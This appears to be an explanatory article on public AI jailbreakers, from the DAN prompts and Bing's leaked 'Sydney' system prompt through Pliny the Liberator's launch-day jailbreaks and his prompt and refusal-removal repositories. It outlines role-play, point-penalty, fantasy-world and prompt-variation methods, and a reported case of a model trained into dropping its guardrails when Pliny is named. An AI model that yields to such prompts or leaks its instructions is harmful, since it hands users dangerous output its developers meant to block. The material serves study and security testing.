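# Celebrity jailbreakers and the race to break each new AI model first

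## Who are the celebrity jailbreakers?

Celebrity jailbreakers are people publicly known for getting AI models to produce what the models' makers trained them to refuse. They compete to break each new model first, and usually announce a success on social media within hours or days of its release. Most of them work under pseudonyms. The best known, who posts on X as Pliny the Liberator, began in 2023, having never broken into any other kind of software. He has a few named associates and a chat community with tens of thousands of members. There is also a large, mostly forgotten crowd of hobbyists, many of whom shared one trick and never posted another.

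### How a refusal works, and how people get round it

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, using patterns from an enormous amount of text. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called this "a very, very complex lookup of words" in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Current models do much more than that phrase suggests, but it is still true, as he pointed out, that the flexibility that lets a chatbot continue almost any kind of text also lets it produce text it shouldn't.

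After this first stage, a model will answer nearly anything, so developers train it further. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. For a request for bomb-making instructions, the preferred answer is a refusal. The model learns to refuse requests that resemble those in the training examples, but it may still answer a request in an unfamiliar form, because this training does not reliably delete what it learned earlier.

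Many developers add classifiers as a second layer of protection. These are separate AI systems that read prompts or replies and block those they classify as dangerous. Developers usually also give the model a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that comes before the user's first message and can include further rules. Together these measures are the model's guardrails. Users sometimes extract the system prompt. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a 21-year-old start-up founder, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to disclose its internal code name, Sydney, and then all of its instructions, including one to keep them confidential.

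A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output its maker trained or set it to refuse. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade, in 13 categories from malware to legal advice, with and without jailbreak prompts found online. GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt. With a jailbreak prompt in front of the question, it answered 69% on average, and with the most effective prompt it answered 99.8%. That prompt comes close to what people in the field call a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all kinds of forbidden request. A narrow jailbreak might work only on requests for medical advice, for example.

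Outside filters did little to stop jailbreaks in 2023. The three that Shen and colleagues tested lowered the success rate of jailbreak prompts by nine, three and two percentage points. Open-weight models have a different weakness, because anyone can download and run them, and can edit their parameters instead of writing jailbreak prompts. By 2026, free software could remove refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 or Google's Gemma 3 in minutes on consumer hardware.

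Jailbreakers often describe their work as red teaming, a term from military exercises for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming usually has the owner's consent, but public jailbreakers mostly don't ask for it. The vocabulary was unsettled at first. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews with people who attacked language models, arrived at the term only by analysing the interviews. It notes that formal red teams barely existed when the interviews took place.

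### From iPhones to DAN

The word "jailbreak" came to AI from phones. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, hackers looked for bugs that would let owners install software Apple had not approved. Apple fixed each bug with an update, and the hackers then looked for bugs in the update. Some of them became minor celebrities. The most prominent was Jay Freeman, known online as "saurik", who built Cydia, an alternative to Apple's App Store. It opened in 2008 and by 2011 had 4.5 million weekly users and $10 million in annual revenue, according to Cult of Mac's *World's fiercest iPhone jailbreaker can be shy in the spotlight*. A shop assistant once recognised Freeman and posted a photograph of the two of them. Freeman found the attention mostly positive but tiring, and fans kept asking him when the next jailbreak would come.

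Much of the role existed before chatbots, including the race after every release, the followers waiting for news, and the quarrel with a large company over what users may do. But Freeman's reputation rested on a product that millions of people used for years. A chatbot jailbreak is a piece of text that anyone can copy and that may stop working within days. It also takes far less technical skill to write, which probably explains why so many people tried it so soon.

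OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider shared a prompt that had ChatGPT play a character called "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". He told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing. Other users of the forum had been making deliberately evil versions of the chatbot, and he wanted a neutral one that merely ignored the preset restrictions. His post rose to the top of the forum. Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working and suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole. They reworded it until it worked again and numbered the new versions DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on.

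DAN 5.0 was the version that went viral, in February 2023. Its author, a Reddit user called SessionGloomy, turned the role-play into a game in which the chatbot lost points for stepping out of character and faced a made-up threat of extinction if it ran out. SessionGloomy told Getahun it was fun to see whether the filters would give way and "how popular my post would get" compared with those of other DAN makers. As far as the coverage shows, nobody was earning money from DAN at that point, but its makers were already competing with one another.

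Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, was the first person to make a recognisable public career out of jailbreaking, and he did it under his own name. In early 2023 he started a website called Jailbreak Chat, where he collected prompts from Reddit and other forums, added some of his own, and let visitors submit more and vote on which ones worked. His newsletter, The Prompt Report, had several thousand followers by April. He told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that getting a forbidden answer was like unlocking the next level. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme, adding that "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models."

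On 30 June 2023, Albert (2023) announced in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* that he had started work as a "resident prompt engineer" at Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes the Claude models. Jailbreak Chat had not been updated since May. He appeared on the interview podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 as the creator of Jailbreak Chat, in *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, and returned a little over a year later as Anthropic's developer relations lead, in *Claude Interpreter*. He now leads what the company calls Claude Relations, according to the speaker profile in AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*. Albert was a public jailbreaker for barely a year, while he was a student. His case shows that the hobby could lead to a job at a leading AI company, though one hire is weak evidence about anyone else's prospects.

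### The crowd of 2023

Shen and colleagues also made the best count of who was writing jailbreaks in that first year. They gathered 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites (including Jailbreak Chat) and two existing datasets. Based on users' labels on their own posts, 1,405 of the prompts were jailbreaks.

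The jailbreak prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which (79%) shared only one. Another 28 accounts (about 3.5%) kept refining jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific was a Discord account that posted 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared. The researchers deliberately did not identify anyone, so we can't tell whether the account's owner ever became known.

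Most jailbreakers were not chasing new models. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website where uploaders had to state which model a prompt was for, 90% of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% were for GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had been out since March. GPT-3.5 was free and GPT-4 cost money, which may explain most of the difference. Some prompt writers on Discord also avoided publicity, asking others to keep prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

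These findings are dated. The models are several generations out of date, and Reddit's main jailbreaking forum, which had 13,500 accounts at the time, was less than a year old. Shen and colleagues picked their Discord servers by searching for the keyword "ChatGPT", and their list does not include the server that Pliny founded in 2023. They also did not collect posts from X directly, though one of the two datasets included prompts from Twitter images. Their figures describe jailbreakers in general and show how rare it was to keep going for even three months, but they cannot show how the few who became famous did so.

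### Four hours in May 2024

At around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and work with images and video. At 2:29 p.m., the X account @elder_plinius posted a prompt that got past its guardrails. VentureBeat (2024), which recorded both times, described the prompt as fairly simple if obscure. It was a template of odd symbols and formatting instructions where anyone could insert a request. With it, ChatGPT would write explicit song lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray.

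A changing group of Reddit users had written the DAN prompts, taking about two months to get from the first version to the fifth. In this case, one well-known person produced a jailbreak in an afternoon, on the day interest in the model peaked, and gave away a prompt that any reader could paste into ChatGPT. VentureBeat followed up with a long interview, printed verbatim.

It is less clear how long the method lasted. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI patched it. Pliny said in the interview that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched any of his jailbreaks, and that a few retries or a couple of changed words would make a supposedly patched prompt work again. Shen and colleagues had measured something similar six months earlier. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 39 of the 55 jailbreak prompts they tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. They then altered a tenth of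 the words in the most effective prompts, which raised the success rate of those prompts from 48% to 86%.

### Pliny and the others

VentureBeat called him "Pliny the Prompter" in a 2024 interview, but he is now better known as "Pliny the Liberator." He said in the interview that he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, which would be late summer 2023, but the same article says he founded his Discord server in May of that year. The nine months were probably a loose guess, and both dates put his start in 2023. At the time he was living on contract work, some of it red teaming. He listed his strengths as jailbreaks, system prompt leaks and prompt injection, a related attack in which text fed to a model overrides its instructions. He credited these skills to practice and intuition, and claimed no formal training in security.

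His Discord server is called BASI PROMPT1NG, or BASI for short. The letters match "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which he said its members ultimately hoped to bring about. It began with Pliny and a handful of friends from Twitter, who dared each other to extract the system prompts of customised versions of ChatGPT and built red-teaming games for one another. By December 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to the notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode in which the server's name appears as "Bossy". Most members presumably read more than they post, so the figure is better evidence of the size of the audience than of the number of working jailbreakers.

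John V, Pliny's partner on that podcast, came to jailbreaking from prompt engineering and computer vision. Latent Space calls him a co-founder of the server, while VentureBeat had credited Pliny alone with founding it. The two are also the public faces of BT6, a much smaller group whose other members are unknown to most outsiders. BT6 describes itself as a white-hat hacker collective, meaning one that breaks into systems to improve their security. By its own account, it has 28 members, whom it calls operators and admitted in two cohorts after vetting them for skill and integrity.

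Outside this circle, reputations tend to rest on a single episode. A hacker who goes by Amadon became known in September 2024 for getting ChatGPT to give instructions for making explosives. He had it play a game set in a fantasy world where its rules supposedly did not apply, a method he described as social engineering, the hacker's term for manipulating people instead of machines. TechCrunch broke the story, GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack* and other articles repeated it, and OpenAI did not comment. The case was more alarming than anything VentureBeat described GPT-4o producing in May, and it brought Amadon a few days of headlines. Walkerspider, who created DAN, and SessionGloomy, who set out to write its most popular version and succeeded, had a similar moment in February 2023. DAN is much better known than Walkerspider, and SessionGloomy has largely dropped out of the coverage.

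Some jailbreakers are much more famous than others, and the difference does not seem to depend on how harmful the material they extracted was. Pliny has jailbroken one model after another under the same name, while Amadon and DAN's creators each had one widely reported success.

### Why they use pseudonyms

Freeman and Albert both made their identities public, and it did them no obvious harm. Apple once offered Freeman a job, and Anthropic hired Albert, so it is fair to ask why most jailbreakers hide their identities.

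Celebrity jailbreakers are breaking the rules of the services they use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes usage policies that cover attempts to circumvent safeguards. The company runs automated systems to flag suspicious accounts, and it can revoke access. It told Metz in 2023 that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but that it would warn, suspend or even ban those who kept submitting prompts that violated its policies. How often it does this to well-known jailbreakers is unclear. Pliny said in 2024 that he had received his "fair share of warnings" but that no provider had ever banned him, and that the companies who contacted him were impressed. A pseudonym on X offers little protection against a ban, since a company could search its own records for the account that first used a published prompt. It does more to keep employers, strangers and the police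 from connecting the posts with a person.

AI jailbreakers have some reason to worry about the law. Pliny told VentureBeat that a reasonable amount of concern was wise, but that it was hard to know what to be concerned about without clear laws on AI jailbreaking. iPhone jailbreakers had more legal protection. Lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation won them an exemption from US copyright law, which came up for renewal every three years, and Freeman testified for it in 2012 and 2015. Even so, Sony sued the 21-year-old George Hotz in 2011 for jailbreaking its PlayStation 3. Freeman and Hotz were altering devices that people had bought, while someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT is sending text to a company's computers under terms that forbid it, so arguments about owning your phone do not obviously apply.

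Jailbreakers can also face harassment from strangers. Walkerspider, who had only written a role-play prompt, gave The Washington Post just his first name, Walker, because he feared being harassed online.

Pliny's pseudonym also gives his anonymous account a character, and readers can recognise it from one launch to the next, which they couldn't do with a string of Reddit usernames. He took the name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman admiral and naturalist who sailed towards Vesuvius during the eruption of 79 AD and died there. He told VentureBeat that he admired the man's curiosity and bravery, and that one of his own favourite beers has the same name. Nobody can test whether the name has brought him more followers than a plain one would have. He and John V have continued to hide their identities long after becoming well known. When they recorded the Latent Space episode in late 2025, their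 first major podcast, the producers altered both voices.

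## How much attention does being first bring?

Breaking a new model first can bring a jailbreaker headlines, and doing it repeatedly can build a large following. It is hard to say how much of that attention comes from being first, because there don't seem to be any published data comparing first jailbreaks with later ones. The evidence is a handful of cases, and several of them suggest that other things matter more.

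### Pliny's launch-day posts

A launch-day post publicly announces, within hours or a few days of a model's release, that someone has broken its guardrails. Pliny's GPT-4o post of May 2024 has the best-documented timing, coming about four hours after OpenAI presented the model. In August 2025 he jailbroke gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. He used the same basic approach as on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so this was news mostly because the models were new. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) credited him with breaking nearly every major OpenAI release of the previous year and a half "within hours or days".

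Anthropic's Fable 5 followed in June 2026, with guardrails meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. A short post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), brought the jailbreak to a wider security audience, though people still dispute how much Pliny had broken.

| Model | Pliny's post | Reported time since release |
|---|---|---|
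| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | About four hours |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | "Day 1" (Dataconomy) |
| DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | Unknown |
| Fable 5 | 10 June 2026 | "Within days" (Schneier) |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Unknown |

The table leaves out views and likes because dated counts are missing for all six posts. X displays both numbers, but they can keep rising while a post stays up, so a count means little without the date it was recorded.

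Even the reported jailbreak times are rough. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, two days before the date on Dataconomy's article, so the headline doesn't establish how many hours Pliny needed. Staged releases add to the uncertainty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) noted that only a limited set of organisations got the model that day, while paying ChatGPT users would get it in "the coming days". Three days later, AGI Agent's newsletter *LLM Daily* (2026) reported that a researcher had jailbroken Astra within 24 hours of its release, and gave the model's date as 5 September. Anyone with early access could have had a head start of a day or more over a rival with an ordinary account.

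The researcher in that report was not Pliny, as far as anyone can tell. There is no clear record of a launch-day post by him for Astra or any other model released in autumn 2026. He may have been slower or doing something else, or perhaps nobody wrote it up.

Retellings also tend to exaggerate Pliny's speed. According to *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, an undated post on a personal blog, he has broken every major model since GPT-4o within hours, "sometimes minutes". The post also says he extracted nuclear weapon plans and meth recipes from GPT-4o on the first afternoon, but the examples in VentureBeat's report were much milder. Dataconomy makes a safer claim, that he has broken "nearly every" OpenAI model within "hours or days".

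### From a post to a reputation

Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes X as a site that has stayed relevant by becoming more niche, where the people who make AI news also debate it, explain it and sometimes break it before other media catch up. New models are one of their main subjects, so a jailbreaker who posts on launch day joins an existing conversation among people who may include the model's developers and the reporters covering it.

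A repost from a prominent figure in AI can bring an unknown jailbreaker to the industry's attention. OpenAI's president did this for Alex Albert in 2023, though it's unclear whether the repost helped Albert get his job at Anthropic. There is no good record of which reposts, by investors or anyone else, brought Pliny the most readers.

The speed of a jailbreak also makes it an easy story to write. The headlines on gpt-oss and Fable 5 both gave the time taken, as did the newsletter's top item on Astra. Readers don't have to understand the method to see that an outsider got past a developer's months of safety work in an afternoon. Schneier's post on Fable 5 was only a few sentences long. One of his readers compared Pliny to the Greek philosopher Diogenes in a comment dated 23 June, nearly two weeks after the jailbreak.

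Longer appearances came much later and had more to do with the series of jailbreaks than with any one of them. In December 2025, more than two years after he started, Pliny appeared on two podcasts. *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025), the 10 December episode of a weekly TWiT technology show, billed him as "the world's most prolific AI red teamer". The Latent Space episode of 16 December went well beyond launch days, covering his prompts, a jailbreaking contest run by Anthropic, and how attackers might split a malicious job among several AI agents.

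Pliny reportedly also appeared on TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025), alongside Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Magazine editors were judging his influence, and most of their readers had never seen a jailbreak prompt, so this recognition differs from the attention a popular post gets.

### How large is the audience?

Pliny's Discord server has the most usable numbers. It had grown to 40,000 members by December 2025, an average of about 1,300 new members a month counting from May 2023. If launch-day posts were driving that growth, we would expect bursts of new members after each launch, but the average can't show whether people joined in bursts or steadily.

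Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and was approaching 900 million by December 2025, according to a news item on the TWiT episode. The number of people who might take an interest in jailbreaking must have grown a lot too.

*The man who breaks every AI in hours* reports that Pliny has more than 100,000 followers on X but doesn't date the figure. There was also a "250,000-person milestone" in October 2026. It is unclear whether this counts X followers, Discord members or a total across several platforms, so the two numbers don't show that his following more than doubled.

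### What scientists get for being first

Scientists have been racing one another for centuries, and sociologists and economists have studied what the winners get. Robert Merton, an American sociologist, wrote the classic account, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). He observed that many of the greatest scientists had fought over priority, the recognition for having done something first. Isaac Newton, for example, quarrelled with Robert Hooke over optics and gravitation, and with Gottfried Leibniz over the invention of calculus.

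Merton thought scientists fight over credit because of how science rewards them. He didn't think vanity could explain it, since some of the people involved were otherwise modest, and friends and bystanders with nothing to gain often joined in. Science exists to extend knowledge, so scientists value originality, and they reward it mainly with recognition. At the highest level, a law or a comet is named after its discoverer. Once scientists publish a result, anyone may use it, so they fiercely defend the credit, which is the only part that still belongs to them.

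Much of this applies to jailbreaking. Pliny, for example, gave away his GPT-4o prompt but kept the credit. Merton also argued that a strong emphasis on originality tempts some scientists to exaggerate or even commit fraud. Jailbreakers presumably face a similar temptation, with fewer people checking their work.

In *Scooped!* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how much scientists lose by coming second, which Merton had not done. They studied structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team deposits its structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which records the date and can keep the structure confidential until the team publishes. Hill and Stein looked for cases where two teams had deposited the same structure before either team's version became public.

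In Hill and Stein's races, both teams had finished the structure before they could see the other's result, so which came out first was largely a matter of luck. A difference in what happened afterwards is therefore mostly due to the order. In a simple comparison of first papers with later ones, the first might do better because stronger teams work faster, or because the later teams were copying.

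The losing teams were 2.5% less likely to publish at all and 18% less likely to publish in one of the field's top ten journals. They also received about 20% fewer citations. The penalty was real but much smaller than in the textbook model of a race, where the winner takes everything. The effects on scientists' later careers were also modest.

Two of Hill and Stein's other results may be more useful for thinking about jailbreakers. Structural biologists who answered their survey considerably overestimated the penalty for coming second, so people can race hard for a prize that is smaller than they think. Hill and Stein also argue that the system favours teams with an established reputation, because other scientists use reputation to decide whose work deserves attention.

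### Where the comparison fails

Several people can claim to have been the first to jailbreak a model without any of them lying, because a model can have many different weaknesses. "First to break GPT-4o" could mean the first person to get rude lyrics out of it or the first to find a universal jailbreak. By contrast, two teams that solve the structure of the same protein have found the same thing.

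Being scooped hurts scientists partly because journal editors may turn down a paper if another team has already published the result. Jailbreakers don't need an editor's approval to post on X, so a rival can put up a second jailbreak an hour later, with a different method or a more alarming output, and present it as news. The loser has usually lost much less work than a scooped biologist would have, and will soon have another model to attack.

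Because of these differences, a jailbreaker should lose less than a scientist by coming second. But scientists go on citing a paper for years, while the excitement over a new model fades quickly. So a jailbreaker may gain a lot by posting during launch week, but little by being first rather than third that week.

### Is being first what pays?

Someone could test this by borrowing Hill and Stein's approach. For each new model, they would collect the public jailbreaks, the time of each post, the account's follower count just before the release, and the post's views a week later. The difference in views between first and second posts from accounts of similar size would roughly show how much attention being first brings. They could also compare Pliny's launch-day posts with his posts from quieter weeks, but this would measure the effect of posting on launch day, when almost anything about the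 new model attracts readers. No such data seem to be public, so the claim that being first brings the attention remains untested.

Being first doesn't explain the attention very well in the known cases. The DAN prompt that went viral was the fifth version, not the first. Amadon made headlines nearly two years after people began jailbreaking ChatGPT, presumably because the output was instructions for making explosives.

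By contrast, being first to break GPT-6 Astra does not seem to have made anyone famous. OpenAI called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. A researcher reported breaking it within a day by combining five methods, one of which hides a forbidden request inside an innocent-looking task. The report appeared on LinkedIn and prompted a discussion on Reddit, and the newsletter AGI Agent made it the top item of the day without naming the researcher. I wouldn't put much weight on a single newsletter item, and the same post from a large account on X might have travelled much further.

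By the time someone publicly breaks a new model, others may already have broken it in private. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert red teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly check the final version. Anyone who announced a jailbreak on launch day would have been behind the institute, but few of their followers would have cared.

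My best guess from these cases would be that a long run of early jailbreaks is worth more than any single first.

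## What do the public prompt repositories contain, and who uses them?

A prompt saved on GitHub can stay public for years, while a launch-day post drops out of sight within days. GitHub is a website where programmers share files in projects called repositories, and it keeps a history of every change. Pliny has three well-known repositories. L1B3RT4S holds jailbreak prompts, CL4R1T4S holds leaked system prompts, and OBLITERATUS is software that removes refusals from open-weight models. The first two names are Latin for "liberty" and "clarity", with digits replacing some letters.

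### The three collections

Pliny sorts the jailbreak prompts in L1B3RT4S by developer. The developers include Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, according to Promptfoo's *Pliny prompt injections for LLMs*, the manual page for a testing tool that uses the collection. It is unclear when he first published it, but *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) mentions a repository of his with jailbreaks for more than 25 models. That is almost certainly L1B3RT4S, so it existed by the start of 2025. There is no reliable total for its stars (GitHub users' public bookmarks), but SourcePulse's *L1B3RT4S*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, shows 1,345 new stars in 30 days around September 2025.

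Pliny created CL4R1T4S on 4 March 2025. According to SourceForge, it has directories for each company or product, containing system prompts, tool instructions and internal guidelines. Ecosyste.ms' *CL4R1T4S* recorded 1,346 stars and 405 forks (copies that other users make under their own accounts) on 24 April 2025. By about November, the repository had 11,645 stars, according to SourcePulse's *CL4R1T4S*.

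The star counts for CL4R1T4S in May 2026 conflict. MeshKore's *CL4R1T4S* (2026) gives 14,140 stars on 15 May, while Beam's *elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S* gives about 26,000 stars and 4,700 forks later the same month. One of the counts was probably wrong or out of date, though a burst of interest could also explain the gap.

OBLITERATUS is the newest of the three. PT Security's *A tool for bypassing LLM censorship has been released publicly* (2026) reported that Pliny released its source code on 5 March 2026. The program looks for the internal signals that lead a model to refuse, then edits the model's parameters to suppress them, without retraining. It had 5,163 stars after about a month, according to SourcePulse's *OBLITERATUS*. Nous Research's *Obliteratus* lists it as an optional skill for the company's AI agent.

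In mvdwoord's *A tool that removes censorship from open-weight LLMs*, a discussion of OBLITERATUS on the forum Hacker News, one commenter complained that the project's introduction was full of AI-written text and misused terms. The commenter also objected to one of its methods, removing whole layers of a trained model to find where refusals come from, because training spreads that behaviour across the model. These are fair reasons to doubt how well the author understands the tool, but they don't show that it fails. Other people had already removed refusals by editing parameters, and OBLITERATUS includes tests of whether an edit worked.

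Pliny is one of several people who collect system prompts, and two papers have drawn on his collection along with others. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merged four collections to study what system prompts contain. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took prompts for 88 products from six collections and checked whether the instructions served users' interests.

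| Collection | Run by | Files in Patsakis and colleagues | Prompts in Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| system_prompts_leaks | Ásgeir Thor Johnson | 231 | 14 |
| system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools | Lucas Valbuena | 112 | 24 |
| CL4R1T4S | Pliny | 66 | 9 |
| TheBigPromptLibrary | 0xeb | Not included | 28 |

CL4R1T4S is the smallest of the three collections with a file count in the table, but it is more popular than its size suggests. TheBigPromptLibrary, which also includes jailbreak prompts, had only 5,081 stars by May 2026, according to SourcePulse's *TheBigPromptLibrary*. Lin and colleagues took three times as many prompts from that library as from CL4R1T4S, but their choices are at best a rough guide to quality because they kept only one copy when several collections covered the same product.

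### What does Pliny get out of them?

A repository gives a jailbreaker a dated public record. If two people claim the same jailbreak, the history shows when each of them posted it, much as the Protein Data Bank dates a new protein structure. The repository's dates are weaker evidence than the data bank's, because the underlying software lets authors set the dates on their own changes, and someone may post a jailbreak long after discovering it.

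Pliny also puts his name in the text itself. The introduction to CL4R1T4S ends "Love, Pliny", and his prompt templates include a separator line that people call the "Pliny divider". Anyone who pastes a whole template into a chatbot or reposts it copies the divider too. The earlier DAN prompts had no such mark, which may be one reason so few people remember who wrote them.

Newcomers can also contribute to the repositories. In a copy of the introduction from June 2025, Pliny asks readers to send in any system prompt they have leaked, extracted or reverse-engineered, with the model's name and, if they know it, the date. They can do this on GitHub or by contacting him on X or Discord. L1B3RT4S received seven proposed changes in the month that SourcePulse covered. OBLITERATUS users can contribute without writing anything, because the project gathers data from their runs. It tells them they are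 "co-authoring the science".

Whether newcomers gain much recognition is less clear. Beam lists only one contributor to CL4R1T4S, so other people's finds may be going in under Pliny's account. LeakHub, a related platform for leaked system prompts, instead gives users points for submissions and ranks them on a leaderboard. It counts a leak as verified once two different users have confirmed it.

### Who uses the jailbreak prompts?

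Hobbyists are the obvious users, but there are no good figures for how many of them run the prompts. A repository's star count doesn't measure use, because starring takes one click and many people never return to what they bookmark.

Use by security testers is better documented. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI products, built L1B3RT4S into its tool as the "Pliny plugin". Each test picks prompts from the collection at random, five by default, and checks whether the customer's AI system handles them properly. The plugin downloads the prompts from Pliny's repository when it runs, so the test stays current, but a company that repeats it a month later may get different prompts, and Pliny can change a commercial security test by editing his own files.

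OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, and said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. Pliny's collection was still among the 157 plugins in Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* in June, and OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, recommends Promptfoo for open-source red teaming. Customers who follow that recommendation can test their products with prompts from Pliny, who is best known for breaking OpenAI's models. It is unknown how many turn on the plugin. Microsoft's free red-teaming toolkit, PyRIT, had added prompts from L1B3RT4S by March 2025, according to its *Releases*.

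Academics collect public jailbreaks on a much larger scale. *SoK* (2025) combined 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources into one dataset. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that designs AI benchmarks, draws its attacks from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. But no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to both name L1B3RT4S as its test data and report how often the prompts worked.

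The closest substitute is *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which tested 73 jailbreak prompts from GitHub, Reddit, Discord and other sources on six small models. Excluding prompts that timed out, 49 of 53 worked on a version of Google's Gemma 3 and 36 of 52 on a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, but only 8 of 55 worked on a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3. These three models have about three billion parameters or fewer and can run on a laptop, so we can't infer from these results how well public prompts work on the leading models.

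For harder tests, some researchers use attacks from outside the public repositories. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from Anthropic's bug bounty or from expert red teamers at the UK and US government institutes. Famous prompts can be misleading tests, because a model that refuses one may have learned to recognise that prompt but still be vulnerable to a new one of the same kind.

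Developers probably train their refusals and classifiers on public jailbreaks, since the prompts are free and directly relevant. They rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to confirm whether they use Pliny's prompts. Criminals could also use the collections, but no publicly documented crime seems to involve one.

### Are the leaked system prompts accurate?

An extracted system prompt may be something the model made up. Maintainers told Lin and colleagues that they check for this by extracting a prompt several times in separate chats and seeing whether the results match. The researchers also compared collections and found that 50 of their 88 prompts had a counterpart for the same product in another collection. In 22 cases, the two texts overlapped by more than 70%. This overlap is weaker evidence of authenticity than it seems, because one maintainer may have copied another.

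Patsakis and colleagues had a better test, because Anthropic publishes part of its system prompts. They compared five official prompts with leaked versions. Four of the leaked versions contained between 76% and 94% of the official text, measured in runs of five words. The fifth, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, contained only 38%. So most of these leaks were at least partly genuine, though the test covered only one company. The leaked versions were on average more than six times as long as the official ones, mainly because they included tool instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish.

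The leaks are a much less reliable record of how prompts changed. About 1,300 to 1,400 words changed from one version to the next in Anthropic's published prompts, compared with about 15,000 in the CL4R1T4S files for Claude. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to inconsistent leaks, so a difference between two CL4R1T4S files may reflect a change in what people managed to extract.

In his introduction, Pliny argues that system prompts contain the "ethical/political frames" that developers build into AI and tell it when to lie or refuse. He writes that a user who can't see them is talking to a "shadow-puppet". But when Patsakis and colleagues used software to classify the text in all four collections, it labeled 58% of the words as instructions about tools and procedures, and about 5% as safety policy. These shares are approximate, because the software was right about only 35 of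 the 48 passages they used to check it.

Lin and colleagues' audit further supports Pliny's case. They found at least one instruction that worked against users' interests in 34 of the 88 products, including one that told the model never to say it was an AI. Only 74 of the audit's 2,420 entries were such instructions, but users would have had no other way to find them.

Leaked prompts also help security researchers build realistic tests. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false memories in AI assistants, reconstructed Claude's system prompt mainly from Johnson's collection. The full text was 252,127 characters long, so the researchers shortened it to save money.

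### From a repository into a model

The public text that developers use for training can include jailbreak repositories. In theory, a prompt could come back like this:

1. Pliny publishes a prompt, and other people copy it into forks, articles and social media posts.
2. A developer's software collects some of those pages as training data, and the filters miss them.
3. During training, the model learns to associate Pliny's name and style with an AI that ignores its rules.
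4. Months later, the developer releases the model. A user mentions Pliny, or types something similar to one of his prompts, and the model continues the pattern it learned.

Marco Figueroa works at 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI. He and Pliny described what they considered a real case of data poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training data. In January 2025, people found that DeepSeek R1, a model from a Chinese company, would ignore its guardrails after a short request that named Pliny and asked the model to liberate itself as he had liberated others. The request worked without a web search, so the model could not have looked him up, and Figueroa concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's repository. Dominick Romano, who hosted discussions about AI on X, had predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

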